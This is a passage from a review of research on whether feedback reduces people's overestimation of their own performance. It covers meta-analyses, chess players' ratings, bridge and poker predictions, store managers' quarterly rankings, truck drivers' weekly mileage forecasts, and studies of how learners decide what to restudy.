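| An outside standard, such as the correct answer or feedback on one's judgement | 11 | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.54 |
| Help with the steps of the solution | 3 | 0.27 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| Training in how to judge one's work | 4 | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
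| A mixture | 3 | 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.24 |
| Later or more frequent self-estimates | 2 | −0.40 | −0.52 to −0.29 |

The third row is the most relevant to feedback. Its average is similar to the overall one, but the true effect could be close to zero or about twice that average. The interventions in the last row did significantly worse than all the single-type interventions. The other types did not differ significantly from one another, so we can't conclude that prompts work better than feedback. Even the last row's result comes from only two quite different studies, one in which children judged their work after a delay and one in which adults rated their confidence more often.

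The setting seems to matter more. The average effect was 0.65 in six laboratory studies but 0.16 in 26 classroom studies. The average was 0.12 among secondary school pupils, the age group Raaijmakers and colleagues studied. A feedback method that works well in a laboratory may therefore do little in a classroom.

Janssen and Lazonder counted only absolute errors, so their figures do not show how much overestimation fell.

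### Why another analysis found more than twice the effect

Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, found an average effect of 0.585 across 46 studies with 5,618 people. Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, includes much more than estimating one's performance. The training included mindfulness, laboratory exercises and classroom teaching, and only about half of the studies used feedback.

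The outcomes also differed. In 35 of the 46 studies, researchers measured metacognition with questionnaires or interviews. In a typical questionnaire, people rate how well they plan, check and adjust their own thinking. People who overrate these abilities score high, so a higher score after training could reflect better self-knowledge or a higher opinion of oneself. Most of the evidence behind the larger figure is therefore of little use for judging whether people's self-estimates match their results.

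Only six studies measured bias. Their average effect was 0.49, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.90. The effect on resolution was 0.33 and not statistically significant.

Zhai and colleagues found larger effects on questionnaire scores with feedback (0.87) than without it (0.39). But this comparison is between different studies, which may also have differed in their training, participants and questionnaires.

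Janssen and Lazonder also summarise other meta-analyses, whose results vary with the studies they include. León and others found an effect of 0.21 on the accuracy of students' self-assessments, and outside standards produced the best results. Gutierrez de Blume found an effect of 0.57 for teaching learning strategies. The two analyses covered different interventions, so the larger figure is not simply a better estimate of the effect of feedback.

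### Missing studies and missing follow-ups

Pooled results can be too high if researchers leave disappointing studies unpublished. Small studies with weak results are especially likely to go unpublished, so the small studies that do appear tend to report larger effects than the big ones. Janssen and Lazonder found no sign of this pattern, but with only 35 studies, tests for it can easily miss a moderate problem. They also left out several studies because they could not obtain the necessary figures.

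Zhai and colleagues found this pattern, and it was highly significant. They report a corrected effect of 0.571, almost the same as the original. But they describe their correction as robust variance estimation, which mainly accounts for several results coming from the same study. It does not correct for missing studies, so the true average could be well below 0.571.

Neither analysis shows how long the improvements last. When a study had tested people at several points in time, Janssen and Lazonder combined the results into one figure. Zhai and colleagues found no significant difference between longer and shorter training programmes, but that comparison doesn't show whether the improvements lasted after the training ended.

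The individual trials do not fill this gap. Raaijmakers' pupils and the participants in all three diagnosis trials made their last self-estimates in the same session as the feedback or straight after it. That was too soon to show a drift back like the one Zimmermann found.

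## Players and workers with years of regular results

Most experiments on feedback give people only a few results, but some competitors and workers have seen their results for years. If enough accurate feedback could eliminate overestimation by itself, these people should show almost none.

### Chess players who know their ratings

Chess organisations rate tournament players on their results, usually with a version of the system that Arpad Elo devised. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. Someone with a rating D points above an opponent's should score, on average,

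1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

| Rating advantage | Expected score | Points in a ten-game match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 89 | 62.5% | 6.3 |
| 200 | 76% | 7.6 |
| 400 | 91% | 9.1 |

After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings move. If K is 20, a common value, beating an equal opponent adds 10 points and losing to one subtracts 10. A rating therefore summarizes a player's results, with recent games counting most.

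Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. The players generally knew their official rating, but on average they thought a rating 89 points higher would reflect their true current ability. By Elo's formula, a player who really was 89 points better than their official rating should score 62.5% against an opponent with the same official rating.

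The players also predicted the results of imaginary ten-game matches. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that players with average ratings expected to win about six games out of ten against an equally rated opponent, and weaker players expected to win even more. The top-rated players' estimates of their ability were about right.

About 29% of the players thought their rating was accurate and 14% thought it was too high, according to Young (2025), writing for the British Psychological Society. The remaining 57% thought it was too low. Because the average of 89 points includes all the players, those who thought their rating was too low must have claimed at least 156 extra points on average. A year later, only 11.3% of them had reached the rating they claimed.

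#### Could the players have been right?

Ratings lag behind ability, but a lag of 89 points can't last long for someone who plays regularly. Suppose a player is 89 points stronger than her rating, K (the most a rating can change in one game) is 20, and her opponents have the same rating as she does, but theirs is accurate. At first she gains about 2.5 points per game. The gap halves in about 25 games, and only about 21 points are left after 50.

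A player who keeps improving is always somewhat underrated. If she gets 100 points stronger every 50 games, her rating will stay about 70 points behind her ability. Some of the children in the survey may have been underrated for this reason. But a player who improved that fast would gain 89 rating points within the next 50 games, and few of the players who felt underrated reached the rating they claimed.

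Luck can't explain the average either. With K at 20, luck typically leaves a rating 30 to 40 points too high or too low, but these errors should roughly cancel out across thousands of players. If the claims had been right and the ratings had caught up, luck would have left about half the players at or above their claimed rating a year later.

The one-year test is rather strict, though. A player rated 1500 who claimed 1656 and then reached 1600 would fail it, although she was right to think she was underrated. Players who entered few tournaments that year also had little chance to reach their claimed rating, whatever their ability. The 11.3% figure is good evidence that the claims were too high on average, but some players were probably underrated by less than they claimed.

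The survey may also have attracted players who were more overconfident than most. Heck and colleagues recruited players through a training app, a magazine and the American chess federation. People who feel underrated may be keener than others to answer questions about ratings, and people who use a training app presumably hope to improve. The true average among tournament players could therefore be lower than 89 points. Self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the researchers saw signs of overconfidence in every demographic group they examined. In an earlier pilot study, one of them approached 159 players individually at tournaments, and these players also seemed overconfident.

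Players may also have understood "true ability" as how well they play on a good day, in which case the 89 points would partly reflect the wording. This explanation fits less well with their predictions for the imaginary matches, since a ten-game match would include bad days too.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Heck argues that chess players have no reason to express excess confidence unless they believe it, because their ratings are so accurate and public. This seems a little too strong, since people can answer a survey with what they hope for without consequence, as some of Serra and DeMarree's students may have done when they predicted their grades.

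The players knew their ratings but thought they were better than those ratings indicated. Selective memory of the kind Zimmermann found in the laboratory would instead have made them remember too high a rating.

### Predictions before chess, poker and bridge events

Players can also be overconfident about a particular event even when they are paid for accurate predictions. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked people at a chess tournament in Portugal and two poker tournaments in California to predict what percentage of the other players they would beat. Accurate predictions earned up to 10 euros at the chess tournament and up to 10 or 20 dollars at the poker tournaments.

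The chess players overestimated their finishing position by 6 to 7 percentile points on average, and the poker players by 7 to 10. The chess players' predictions were related to their results, while the poker players' predictions were no better than random guesses. This difference makes sense because luck matters more in poker and poker players know less about their opponents, whereas the chess organisers had posted everyone's rating at the entrance. Players could have made better predictions by using what they knew about the competition.

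The payments may have done little to discourage wishful predictions. A prediction earned nothing if it was off by more than about four or five percentile points. A poker player of average skill could reasonably think almost every finishing position equally likely, and would then expect to earn about as much by predicting the 70th percentile as the 50th. Park and Santos-Pinto therefore also offered players a choice of bets on their own performance. At the second poker tournament, 78.6% chose a bet that paid only if they finished in the top half or higher, compared with 63.8% at the chess tournament. The chess players' bets were only weak evidence of overconfidence.

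In *Unskilled and optimistic* (Simons, 2013), members of a local bridge club predicted their results before each session for two months. After each session, they received their results and learned how accurate their predictions had been, which makes the study a stronger test of feedback. Different pairs played the same hands, so good cards didn't give anyone much of an advantage.

The players kept predicting better results than they got, and the weaker players overestimated the most. Yet they knew how skilled they were compared with the others, and their memories of past results were not biased. Simons suggests that people can judge their usual performance correctly and still think they will "do better this time".

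This distinction helps explain why years of results may not correct people's predictions. A player who averages 48% can be quite sure of that figure and still expect 52% tonight, perhaps because she has been practising or has a new partner. After a bad night, she accepts that she did badly but remains just as optimistic about the next one. Similarly, many of the Baltimore pupils who correctly remembered a bad grade seem to have expected a better one next time.

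Paying bridge players for accuracy did not improve their predictions in another study. For *Calibration and incentives* (2022), Krawczyk and Wilamowski collected 2,318 predictions from 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw. In bridge, one player, the declarer, tries to win at least as many tricks as their side has promised. Before play began on each hand, everyone at the table could write down the probability that the declarer would succeed.

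Declarers succeeded about 40% of the time when players had thought success impossible or very unlikely, and only about 75% of the time when players had thought it certain or almost certain. Three randomly chosen players won money at each tournament. At two of the tournaments they received up to 200 zloty (about 46 euros) depending on their accuracy, and at the other two they received a fixed 100 zloty. Predictions were no more accurate when the prize depended on accuracy, but the incentive was small because so few players won money.

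Players were too certain, but their errors seem to have had little to do with wishful thinking or with what they thought of their own skill, because the declarers' opponents, who wanted the contract to fail, made much the same predictions as the declarers. Krawczyk and Wilamowski took their basic design from a 1987 study by Gideon Keren, who found that expert bridge players were well calibrated while amateurs were overconfident. However, people who reach expert level may have been better judges from the start.

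### Store managers who see their rank every quarter

Work usually provides less precise feedback than chess, but the managers Huffman and colleagues studied received a lot of it. They worked for a chain of food and drink stores that ranked all its managers every quarter, based on profits, sales growth, a rating by an undercover shopper and a regional manager's assessment. Each manager received the full ranking and discussed it with a senior colleague.

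The managers also had good reason to care about their rank. The median bonus was about 36% of basic quarterly pay for those in the top fifth and 13% for those in the bottom fifth. The firm held parties for the best performers and described the ranking as the main measure of a good manager.

In late 2015, Huffman and colleagues visited meetings of these managers and asked 239 of them to predict which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in. Managers who were right received about $22. The firm did not see their answers.

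A third of the managers predicted they would finish in the top fifth, and only about a tenth predicted the bottom fifth. This is not enough to show overconfidence, because the managers named only the fifth they thought most likely. Benoît and Dubra showed that almost everyone could rationally think the top fifth slightly more likely than each of the others. Huffman and colleagues also applied a statistical test to just the predictions and that quarter's results, and could not rule out that the managers were rational.

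They therefore used the firm's records to work out what each manager should have predicted. This table shows how the managers' predictions compared with the results and with forecasts based on the records:

| Comparison | Manager's prediction was higher | The same | Lower | Average difference (fifths of the ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result that quarter | 47% | 35% | 17% | +0.60 |
| Statistical forecast from eight past quarters | 48% | 31% | 21% | +0.47 |
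| Manager's most common past result | 43% | 32% | 25% | +0.41 |
| Model of a Bayesian learner | 45% | 29% | 26% | |

The second row covers only the 77 managers with long enough records. The managers could have reduced their overconfidence without doing any statistics by predicting a repeat of their most common result, much as Foster's students could have predicted a repeat of their last exam score.

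Some managers' errors were less serious than the table may suggest, because managers' ranks varied a lot from quarter to quarter. Of the managers who finished in the middle fifth in one quarter, 27% did so again in the next and 20% finished one fifth higher. If a manager knew only that her last result was in the middle fifth, predicting the next fifth up would lower her chance of winning the $22 from 27% to 20%, an average loss of about $1.50. But if managers were guessing between similar options, they should have guessed too low about as often as too high.

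#### Did experience help?

Managers with at least two years of experience were about as overconfident as those with less. Their predictions matched the actual results about 35% of the time, compared with 36% for the less experienced managers.

Two years gives a manager only about eight quarterly results, and those results are noisy. If her original expectation deserved as much weight as four results, the Bayesian benchmark implies that two thirds of her initial overestimation should have disappeared after eight. If it deserved as much weight as ten results, less than half should have disappeared. A small sample could easily miss that smaller drop, so the manager data are weaker evidence of permanent overconfidence than the chess players' 19 years of experience. The manager data also compare different people, since the researchers asked each manager for a prediction only once.

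#### Testing for private information

A manager might reasonably predict a better result than her record suggests if she knows something the record doesn't show. For example, she may have hired a good assistant or solved a problem that hurt last quarter's sales. Huffman and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

One test compared managers with different amounts of experience. Good news from before they took the job might make new managers optimistic, but a long record should outweigh it. If managers kept getting useful private news on the job, those with more experience should have learned to predict better. The more experienced managers were neither less optimistic nor more accurate.

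Huffman and colleagues also calculated how much of the managers' overprediction private information could explain. If managers are rational, the probabilities they assign must match actual results on average. Of the managers who finished in the bottom fifth one quarter, only 5% reached the top fifth the next quarter. A manager who thinks the top fifth is her most likely result must give it a probability of at least 20%, since there are only five possibilities. At most 25% of these managers could therefore rationally predict the top fifth, because otherwise more than 5% would have to reach it.

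Under this simple limit, private information could still explain why 14% of managers whose statistical forecast was the bottom fifth predicted the top fifth. Huffman and colleagues therefore built a model that applied such limits to all of the managers' predictions together and let the private information take whatever form best fitted them. Even then, the model was far from matching the data, and the information it required seemed implausible.

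Private information also gives no obvious reason for managers to misremember their past results, which many of them did.

#### Memories of past rankings

The researchers asked managers to recall their rank from the second quarter of 2015, which they had learned roughly two months earlier. Managers earned $1.50 if their answer was within ten places of their true rank. 56% of managers remembered a rank more than ten places better than their true one, and 24% remembered a rank more than ten places worse. On average, managers remembered their rank as more than 30 places better than it was.

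The best performers remembered their rank quite accurately, while those below them made more and larger errors, mostly flattering ones. Self-protective memory would produce this pattern. The errors were still flattering on average when Huffman and colleagues excluded the bottom fifth, so the pattern isn't only due to the lowest-ranked managers having little room to remember a worse result. Managers also remembered a score for their whole area better than measures of their own performance, and their errors about it were less flattering.

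Managers who recalled their past results too favorably were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to make an overconfident prediction, after controlling for their actual past performance. This estimate is based on only 75 managers. With a different measure of overconfidence and 120 managers, the difference was 15 points and only weakly significant.

The link between the managers' false memories and their predictions doesn't show that the memories caused the predictions. Confidence may have shaped the memories instead, as it may have with the Baltimore pupils' grades, and Huffman and colleagues accept that both errors could come from the same wish to think well of oneself. But when they added biased memory to their model of a Bayesian learner, they could no longer statistically reject it as an account of the managers' predictions. Selective memory is therefore a plausible explanation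 for the managers' overconfidence, even though it doesn't fit the chess and bridge players.

These overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, although they hired fewer assistant managers and gave their employees less freedom to make decisions. If their optimism did little visible harm, they and the firm had little reason to question it.

### Truck drivers who predict their miles every week

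Huffman and colleagues had only one prediction from each manager, but Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, followed drivers' predictions for up to two years. They studied 895 newly trained long-distance drivers at a large American trucking firm. Each week, drivers received a message on the truck's computer asking about how many paid miles they expected to cover in the next pay week. The firm paid by the mile, so drivers had a regular and fairly clear record of how they did.

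At first, drivers overestimated their weekly miles by about 500 on average, or 25% of what they actually drove. The error shrank very slowly, and after 100 weeks it was still 150 to 200 miles.

#### How slow this is

The drivers' slow learning is partly understandable, because their weekly miles varied widely. About a tenth of weekly totals were below 900 miles and another tenth were above 2,940. Weather, traffic, loading times and the jobs drivers happened to get all affected the totals. If luck typically moves a driver's weekly total by 800 miles, he can learn little from one bad week.

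But he should learn a lot from 100 weeks of results. Suppose he overestimates his mileage by 500 miles but is appropriately unsure, thinking his estimate could easily be off by that much. By Bayes's rule, he should give that estimate about as much weight as two and a half weeks of results. The table compares him with the actual drivers.

| Weeks of results | Overestimation with Bayes's rule | Actual average overestimation |
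|---|---|---|
| 0 (or the first weeks on the job) | 500 miles | About 500 miles |
| 10 | About 100 miles | |
| 100 | About 12 miles | 150 to 200 miles |

A rational driver would learn as slowly as the actual drivers did only if he gave his first expectation as much weight as about a year's results. He would have to start out sure that he knew his average to within about 110 miles, even though his estimate was off by 500. Hoffman and Burks used a detailed model of drivers' beliefs and decisions to quit, and similarly estimated that drivers learned much more slowly than Bayes's rule implies.

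The drivers learned somewhat from their results. When a driver's average mileage rose, his predictions rose too, and drivers relied more on their past mileage the longer they had worked. They overestimated in only 65% of weeks, and some were well calibrated throughout.

Still, the drivers could have used their records much better. Among drivers who had made the same prediction, those whose past average was 100 miles higher drove about 72 miles more the next week. Among drivers with the same past average, those who predicted 100 miles more drove only about 7 miles more. Some of this difference may be because drivers typed rough or rounded numbers, which would make their predictions look less informative than their real beliefs.

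#### Pay, warnings and other explanations

Drivers might have reported a target, or the miles they would cover if nothing went wrong, instead of the miles they expected to drive. To test this, Hoffman and Burks offered some of 272 drivers at a second firm up to $10 a week for accurate predictions, and later offered some of them up to $50. Neither payment had a significant effect. The average overestimate at this firm was about 250 miles. The results rule out either payment having removed all of it, but are too uncertain to rule out a smaller effect. The $10 payment could have lowered predictions by as much as 131 miles, about half of the overestimate.

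Other drivers at the second firm learned about overconfidence among truck drivers. Their predictions fell somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade with time. Zimmermann found a similar drift back, although these drivers had learned about a common mistake rather than their own results.

Drivers may also have misjudged the job rather than their own ability. A new driver might know how well he plans routes but expect the firm to give him more work than it does. The students in Prague similarly had to learn how hard their school's exams were. Misjudging the job could account for much of the initial 500-mile overestimate, but it explains less well why drivers still overestimated by 150 to 200 miles after nearly two years with the firm.

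Nobody told the drivers how far off their past predictions had been. Hoffman and Burks think this feedback might have reduced the drivers' errors, as it did for Benson and Önkal's football forecasters.

A firm may not want to correct its drivers' overestimates. Drivers who predicted 100 more miles a week were about 6% less likely to quit at any given time, and when a driver leaves early, the firm loses what it spent on training him. When Hoffman and Burks simulated drivers with accurate beliefs, the drivers were moderately better off, but the firm's profits fell substantially.

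### Why weather forecasters do better

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who learn from regular feedback. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain were very well calibrated. When forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time.

Weather forecasters' feedback has clear advantages. Hundreds of times a year, they give a probability of rain and find out within a day or so whether it rained. They can also compare their forecasts with long records of how often it rains in the same place and season. Meteorologists have a standard way to score these forecasts, the Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised for this purpose. A truck driver who typed in a weekly prediction also got frequent results, but nobody scored his predictions.

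Forecasters, however, judge the weather rather than themselves. A forecaster who sees rain after giving it a 10% chance can correct her future probabilities without lowering her opinion of herself. Her calibration is therefore weak evidence that the same feedback would correct a chess player's view of his own strength.

However, people can be poorly calibrated even when they judge something outside themselves. Simons describes a study by Massey, Simmons and Armor in which football fans kept overestimating their favourite team's chances, although they learned each week whether they had been right. The fans cared about the result but had no control over it. Hoffman and Burks mention a study by Moore and others in which people who forecast political events for up to three years remained slightly overconfident. The amateur bridge players in Warsaw were poorly calibrated even about contracts they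 were trying to defeat.

These comparisons suggest that weather forecasters benefit from seeing similar cases, getting quick results, recording probabilities and having little personal stake in the answer. The studies don't show how much each factor matters, because the groups differ in too many other ways.

### What feedback may have achieved anyway

Everyone in these studies had feedback, so it may have reduced overestimation even though some remained. Chess players who had never seen a rating might have overestimated themselves by 300 points instead of 89. The truck drivers' initial error fell by more than half, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of this came from seeing their results. Drivers may also have become faster, bringing their miles closer to their predictions.

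One rough comparison suggests that regular results reduce overestimation. Huffman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which new truck drivers took a number test and predicted which fifth of the group they would finish in. Of those who finished in the bottom fifth, 95% had predicted the middle fifth or higher. Among the store managers who finished in the bottom fifth, only 51% had done so. The managers received a ranking every quarter, and about half had been with the company for at least two and a half years, whereas the drivers had no series of past results on the test. But the two groups were different people doing different tasks, so the gap could have other causes.

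The people who remain in a job or sport may also differ from those who leave. About 6% of the store managers left their job each quarter, or almost 40% over two years at that rate. If those who learned they were below average tended to leave, the experienced managers would seem to have learned nothing. Huffman and colleagues found no significant link between overconfidence and staying, so such departures probably aren't the main explanation for their results.

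Dropout is a more serious concern for the truck drivers, because those with higher expectations were more likely to stay. The average prediction would have risen as the others left, even if no driver's prediction changed. Hoffman and Burks therefore looked separately at drivers who stayed for at least 75 weeks and found that their overestimation followed a similar path. This rules out the changing group as the main reason why the decline was slow, but it doesn't show how drivers who quit early would have judged themselves after two years.

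On average, only 28% of drivers answered each weekly question, and 38% never answered any. Hoffman and Burks got similar results when they gave more weight to the kinds of drivers who seldom answered, but the weighting can correct only for differences they could measure.

Tournament chess probably has a similar problem, since people can stop playing. Players who accept that they have reached their limit may lose interest, while those who believe they are 150 points better than their rating have a reason to enter the next tournament. Surveys of active players would then include too many who overestimate themselves, however well those who quit had learned from their results.

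## Learning when feedback is scarce

Truck drivers and chess players who compete regularly see their results often, but many people wait much longer. An employee may have one review a year, and someone who took a first-aid course may go years without finding out whether they can still give first aid. People who get fewer results learn more slowly, even if they remember every one. If corrections also fade, as they did in Zimmermann's experiment, the time between results matters as well as their number.

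### How the gap between tests could matter

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of how real people behave. Suppose a student starts out overestimating herself by 15 points, and each test result halves her overestimation at that moment. Before the next test, a share r of her total correction (the drop from the original 15) wears off. If she overestimates herself by x points just before one test, then just before the next she overestimates herself by

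x/2 + r × (15 − x/2)

After enough tests, this settles at 30r / (1 + r).

| Overestimation | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first test | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Before the second test | 7.5 | 9 | 11.3 | 13.5 |
| Eventually, before each test | 0 | 5 | 10 | 13.3 |
| Eventually, just after each test | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.7 |

If a fifth of the remaining correction wears off each month, r is 0.2 for monthly tests and about 0.8 for tests seven months apart. The student ends up overestimating herself by 5 points before each test if she is tested monthly, but by about 13 points if she is tested every seven months, which is hardly better than never being tested. Yet a researcher who questioned her just before and after each test would see her overestimation halve every time.

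There is very little evidence about the real value of r. In Zimmermann's experiment, the effect of bad news was about 14 points on the same day and 4 points a month later, which would make r about 0.7 for a month. Coffman's students lost about a fifth of their reaction to bad news within a week, but none of it when compared with students who got no feedback. Both experiments gave people only one round of feedback on each test, so neither shows what happens after further rounds.

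Several other assumptions are also untested. The same share of the correction may not wear off every time, since a fifth bad result is harder to forget or explain away than a first. The student may also drift back towards a lower level than her original 15, in which case her overestimation could keep shrinking however long the gaps were. But she may not halve her error every time. A student who thinks her ability is fixed has reason to give each new result less weight than the last, and if her corrections still wore off at the same rate, she would end up closer to 15.

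The illustration also assumes that her ability stays the same between tests. In a review of research on how students study, Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) describe an experiment in which people predicted much the same test performance whether the test was immediate, a week away or a year away. The participants knew that people forget, but they took this into account only when the experimenters drew attention to it. Long gaps could therefore increase overestimation even if people remembered all their bad results, because their skills may fade without their noticing, as seems to have happened to the Zurich medical students.

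### Deciding what to practise and when to stop

Between tests, people must judge for themselves what they still need to practise. Bjork and colleagues report that students often study until they think they know enough, and that in experiments they tend to drop material too early. In another experiment, people who had studied word pairs once overestimated how much they already knew and underestimated how much they would gain from studying the pairs again, and both mistakes give people a reason to stop studying.

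Children and teenagers also act on their self-estimates. *A short‐term longitudinal study linking adolescents' metacognition, learning, and social friendship networks* reports that adolescents more often chose to restudy items they were less confident about. In *Developmental Improvements and Persisting Difficulties in Children’s Metacognitive Monitoring and Control Skills*, primary school children's study decisions followed their judgements more closely than their judgements followed their performance. The children correctly answered only 37% of the items they had chosen not to restudy, compared with 27% of those they restudied.

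In *Young Learners’ Regulation of Practice Behavior in Adaptive Learning Technologies*, Molenaar, Horvers and Dijkstra (2019) looked for the same problem in ordinary arithmetic lessons. The 71 Dutch pupils in the study, aged 10 to 12, practised on tablets that adjusted the difficulty to their level. About half of them set a goal before each lesson and afterwards rated the level they had reached. Molenaar and colleagues reasoned that a pupil who thinks she has reached her goal will stop practising or make less effort. They found that pupils who rated themselves above their goal also tended to rate themselves above their actual level, and concluded that these pupils were likely to practise too little.

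This conclusion is an inference from what pupils said, since the researchers did not observe anyone stopping too early. Errors in pupils' ratings of their level were unrelated to how many problems they solved or how much they learned. Pupils practised for the rest of the lesson, so they had limited freedom to stop. The researchers also calculated both kinds of overestimation from the same self-rating, so a pupil who rated herself generously would tend to score high on both. Based on the published averages and spreads, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 in the first lesson, compared with the actual correlation of 0.6.

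In the two lessons with enough data, about 60% of these pupils underestimated their level, so they were not overconfident as a group. By the same reasoning, underestimating their level would lead them to practise more than they needed.

#### Better judgement, better choices

There is stronger evidence that accurate self-assessment helps people choose what to study. In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, 2003), 66 students read six encyclopedia articles and rated how well they understood each one. Before the ratings, one group wrote five keywords for each article after reading all six, a second wrote them right after reading each article, and a third wrote none. Everyone then took a test, learned their total score, reread as many articles as they liked and took a longer test.

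Writing keywords after a delay made students' ratings much better at distinguishing the articles they had understood from those they had not. The likely reason is that after a delay, students could list only what they had really retained. They also made better choices about what to reread:

| | Keywords after a delay | Keywords straight away | No keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles reread | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
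| First test: articles later reread | 27% | 43% | 44% |
| First test: other articles | 78% | 49% | 55% |
| Second test: reread articles | 71% | 51% | 57% |
| Second test: other articles | 67% | 46% | 60% |

On the second test, the delayed-keyword group answered about 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 52% and 56% in the other groups. The three groups had done about equally well on the first test and reread similar numbers of articles, so the advantage probably came from choosing better which articles to reread. Some of the jump from 27% to 71% must be regression to the mean, because students chose to reread articles on which they had just done badly, but regression doesn't explain why this group did better overall.

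The experiment was about resolution, though, not overestimation. A student who overrated her understanding of every article by the same amount would still know which ones to reread first, but she might reread too few.

Even accurate self-estimates don't guarantee good decisions. In *Optimizing self-regulated study* (Kornell and Bjork, 2008), students learned English–Swahili word pairs from computerised flashcards, with ten minutes for each list of 20. For one of the two lists, they could drop cards they no longer wanted to study. Across four experiments, being able to drop cards made students remember slightly less.

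In the second experiment, some students also estimated their chance of remembering each card as they dropped it. Their estimates averaged 51%, and they later remembered 56% of these words, so they were not overconfident. They knowingly dropped cards they had only about an even chance of remembering. A third of all students in the experiment dropped every card before the ten minutes were up. Without these students, the disadvantage was small and could easily have been due to chance. It seems that they misjudged the value of further practice, and better self-knowledge would not have corrected that.

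### Drawing the wrong lesson from a result

Results that come rarely may also be hard to interpret. A salesperson who has a bad year may have overestimated either her selling ability or her product. Heidhues and colleagues' theory predicts that someone who won't lower her opinion of herself will blame the product, and that her mistake about the product can grow as more results come in.

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested this with 171 men in Bonn. The men took an intelligence test and, a week later, estimated their rank in the group. They then tried to guess hidden whole numbers between −10 and 10, with four guesses for each. After every guess they saw their payoff, apart from a small random amount:

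payoff = 20 + 0.8 × (28.6 × rank + number − 0.48 × error)

Here rank runs from 0 at the bottom of the group to 1 at the top, and error is the distance between the guess and the hidden number. A low payoff could therefore mean a low rank, a low number or a bad guess. Participants had tables showing which combinations of rank and number fitted each payoff.

Suppose a man's true rank is 0.5, but he is sure that it is 0.7, and the hidden number is 0.

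| His guess | Payoff he expects | Payoff he gets | Number he infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 31.4 | −4 |
| −4 | 32.8 | 29.9 | −6 |
| −6 | 31.2 | 29.1 | −8 |

His first guess was right, but he thinks a man of his rank should have earned more, so he concludes the number must be lower. This makes his next guess worse and his next payoff smaller, which he again takes as evidence of a lower number. He had a clue that he was wrong, because moving his guess from 0 to −4 lowered his payoff by about 1.5, whereas it would have raised it by about that much if the number really had been −4.

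The real participants behaved similarly, though less extremely than the theory predicts. The 79 men who overestimated their rank were too low by an average of 3.7 on the second guess, 4.2 on the third and 4.5 on the fourth. In other rounds, where the feedback after the second and third guesses still depended only on the first guess and so contained no new information, their guesses stayed about 3 too low. Feedback with new information had therefore made their beliefs about the hidden number less accurate.

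These men's average overestimate of their own rank did fall, from 29.4 to 16.5 percentile points after six rounds, but almost 80% of them were still overconfident. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, since Götte and Kozakiewicz had classed the men as overconfident based on their first estimates.

Another 155 participants did the same task, but their payoffs depended on a stranger's rank. Those who overestimated the stranger's rank also guessed wrong, but their last guesses were about 1.1 closer to the hidden number than those of the men who had overestimated their own rank, and more of them ended up with an accurate belief about the rank (27% compared with 18%). So wanting to think well of oneself makes this problem worse, but any firm mistake about ability can cause it.

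This matters for people who get few results, because giving them more may not be enough. The men would have found the hidden number much faster if someone had told them their rank. Similarly, the salesperson might learn more from seeing how her colleagues did with the same product than from another year of her own sales figures.

### Does overconfidence help children keep trying?

Correcting overestimation could do harm if it made people give up. People worry about this especially with children, who usually overestimate what they can do. In a widely cited 2007 study, children studied several lists of words, and before each one they predicted how many words they would remember. The most overconfident children seemed to improve more over the lists, or decline less, than the others. The researchers suggested that overconfidence had kept these children trying.

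In *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children’s Learning?*, Hu, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 30 children aged 6 to 8 and found the same pattern. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All*, the highly overconfident children had started with lower scores, and the two groups did equally well later on.

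The problem was how researchers had sorted the children. Suppose two children each remember 6 words on average, and both predict 8. One has bad luck on the first list and remembers 4, so she counts as overconfident by 4 words. The other remembers 8 and does not count as overconfident. On the next list, luck is average and both remember 6. The "overconfident" child seems to have improved by 2 words and the other seems to have got worse by 2, although they have the same memory and confidence.

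Hu and colleagues confirmed this with computer simulations of 1,000 children each. The 2007 method made overconfidence look helpful even when it had no effect on learning in the simulation.

The researchers then told 64 children that a device they were wearing measured their memory from their brain activity. They told a random half that their memory was excellent and the other half that it was poor. This changed the children's confidence, but recall changed in much the same way in both groups over the task. When the researchers sorted the same children by the 2007 method, the apparent benefit of overconfidence came back.

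This is convincing evidence that the 2007 result was a statistical artefact, but weaker evidence that confidence never helps. With about 32 children in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, and remembering lists of words for a researcher may not require much persistence. Confidence might matter more when a child is deciding whether to continue with the violin after a bad year. The truck drivers who expected to drive more miles were less likely to quit, although staying was not clearly good for them.

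### Errors that come back after correction

People who learn the correct answer after making a mistake may later repeat the mistake. In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011), people answered general science questions, rated their confidence in each answer and then saw the correct one. Half answered the same questions again immediately, and the other half did so a week later.

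People were more likely to correct errors they had been confident about, perhaps because being wrong surprised them. This was still true after a week, although they corrected fewer errors overall than they had immediately. When they failed to correct an error, they were more likely to repeat their original wrong answer if they had been confident in it.

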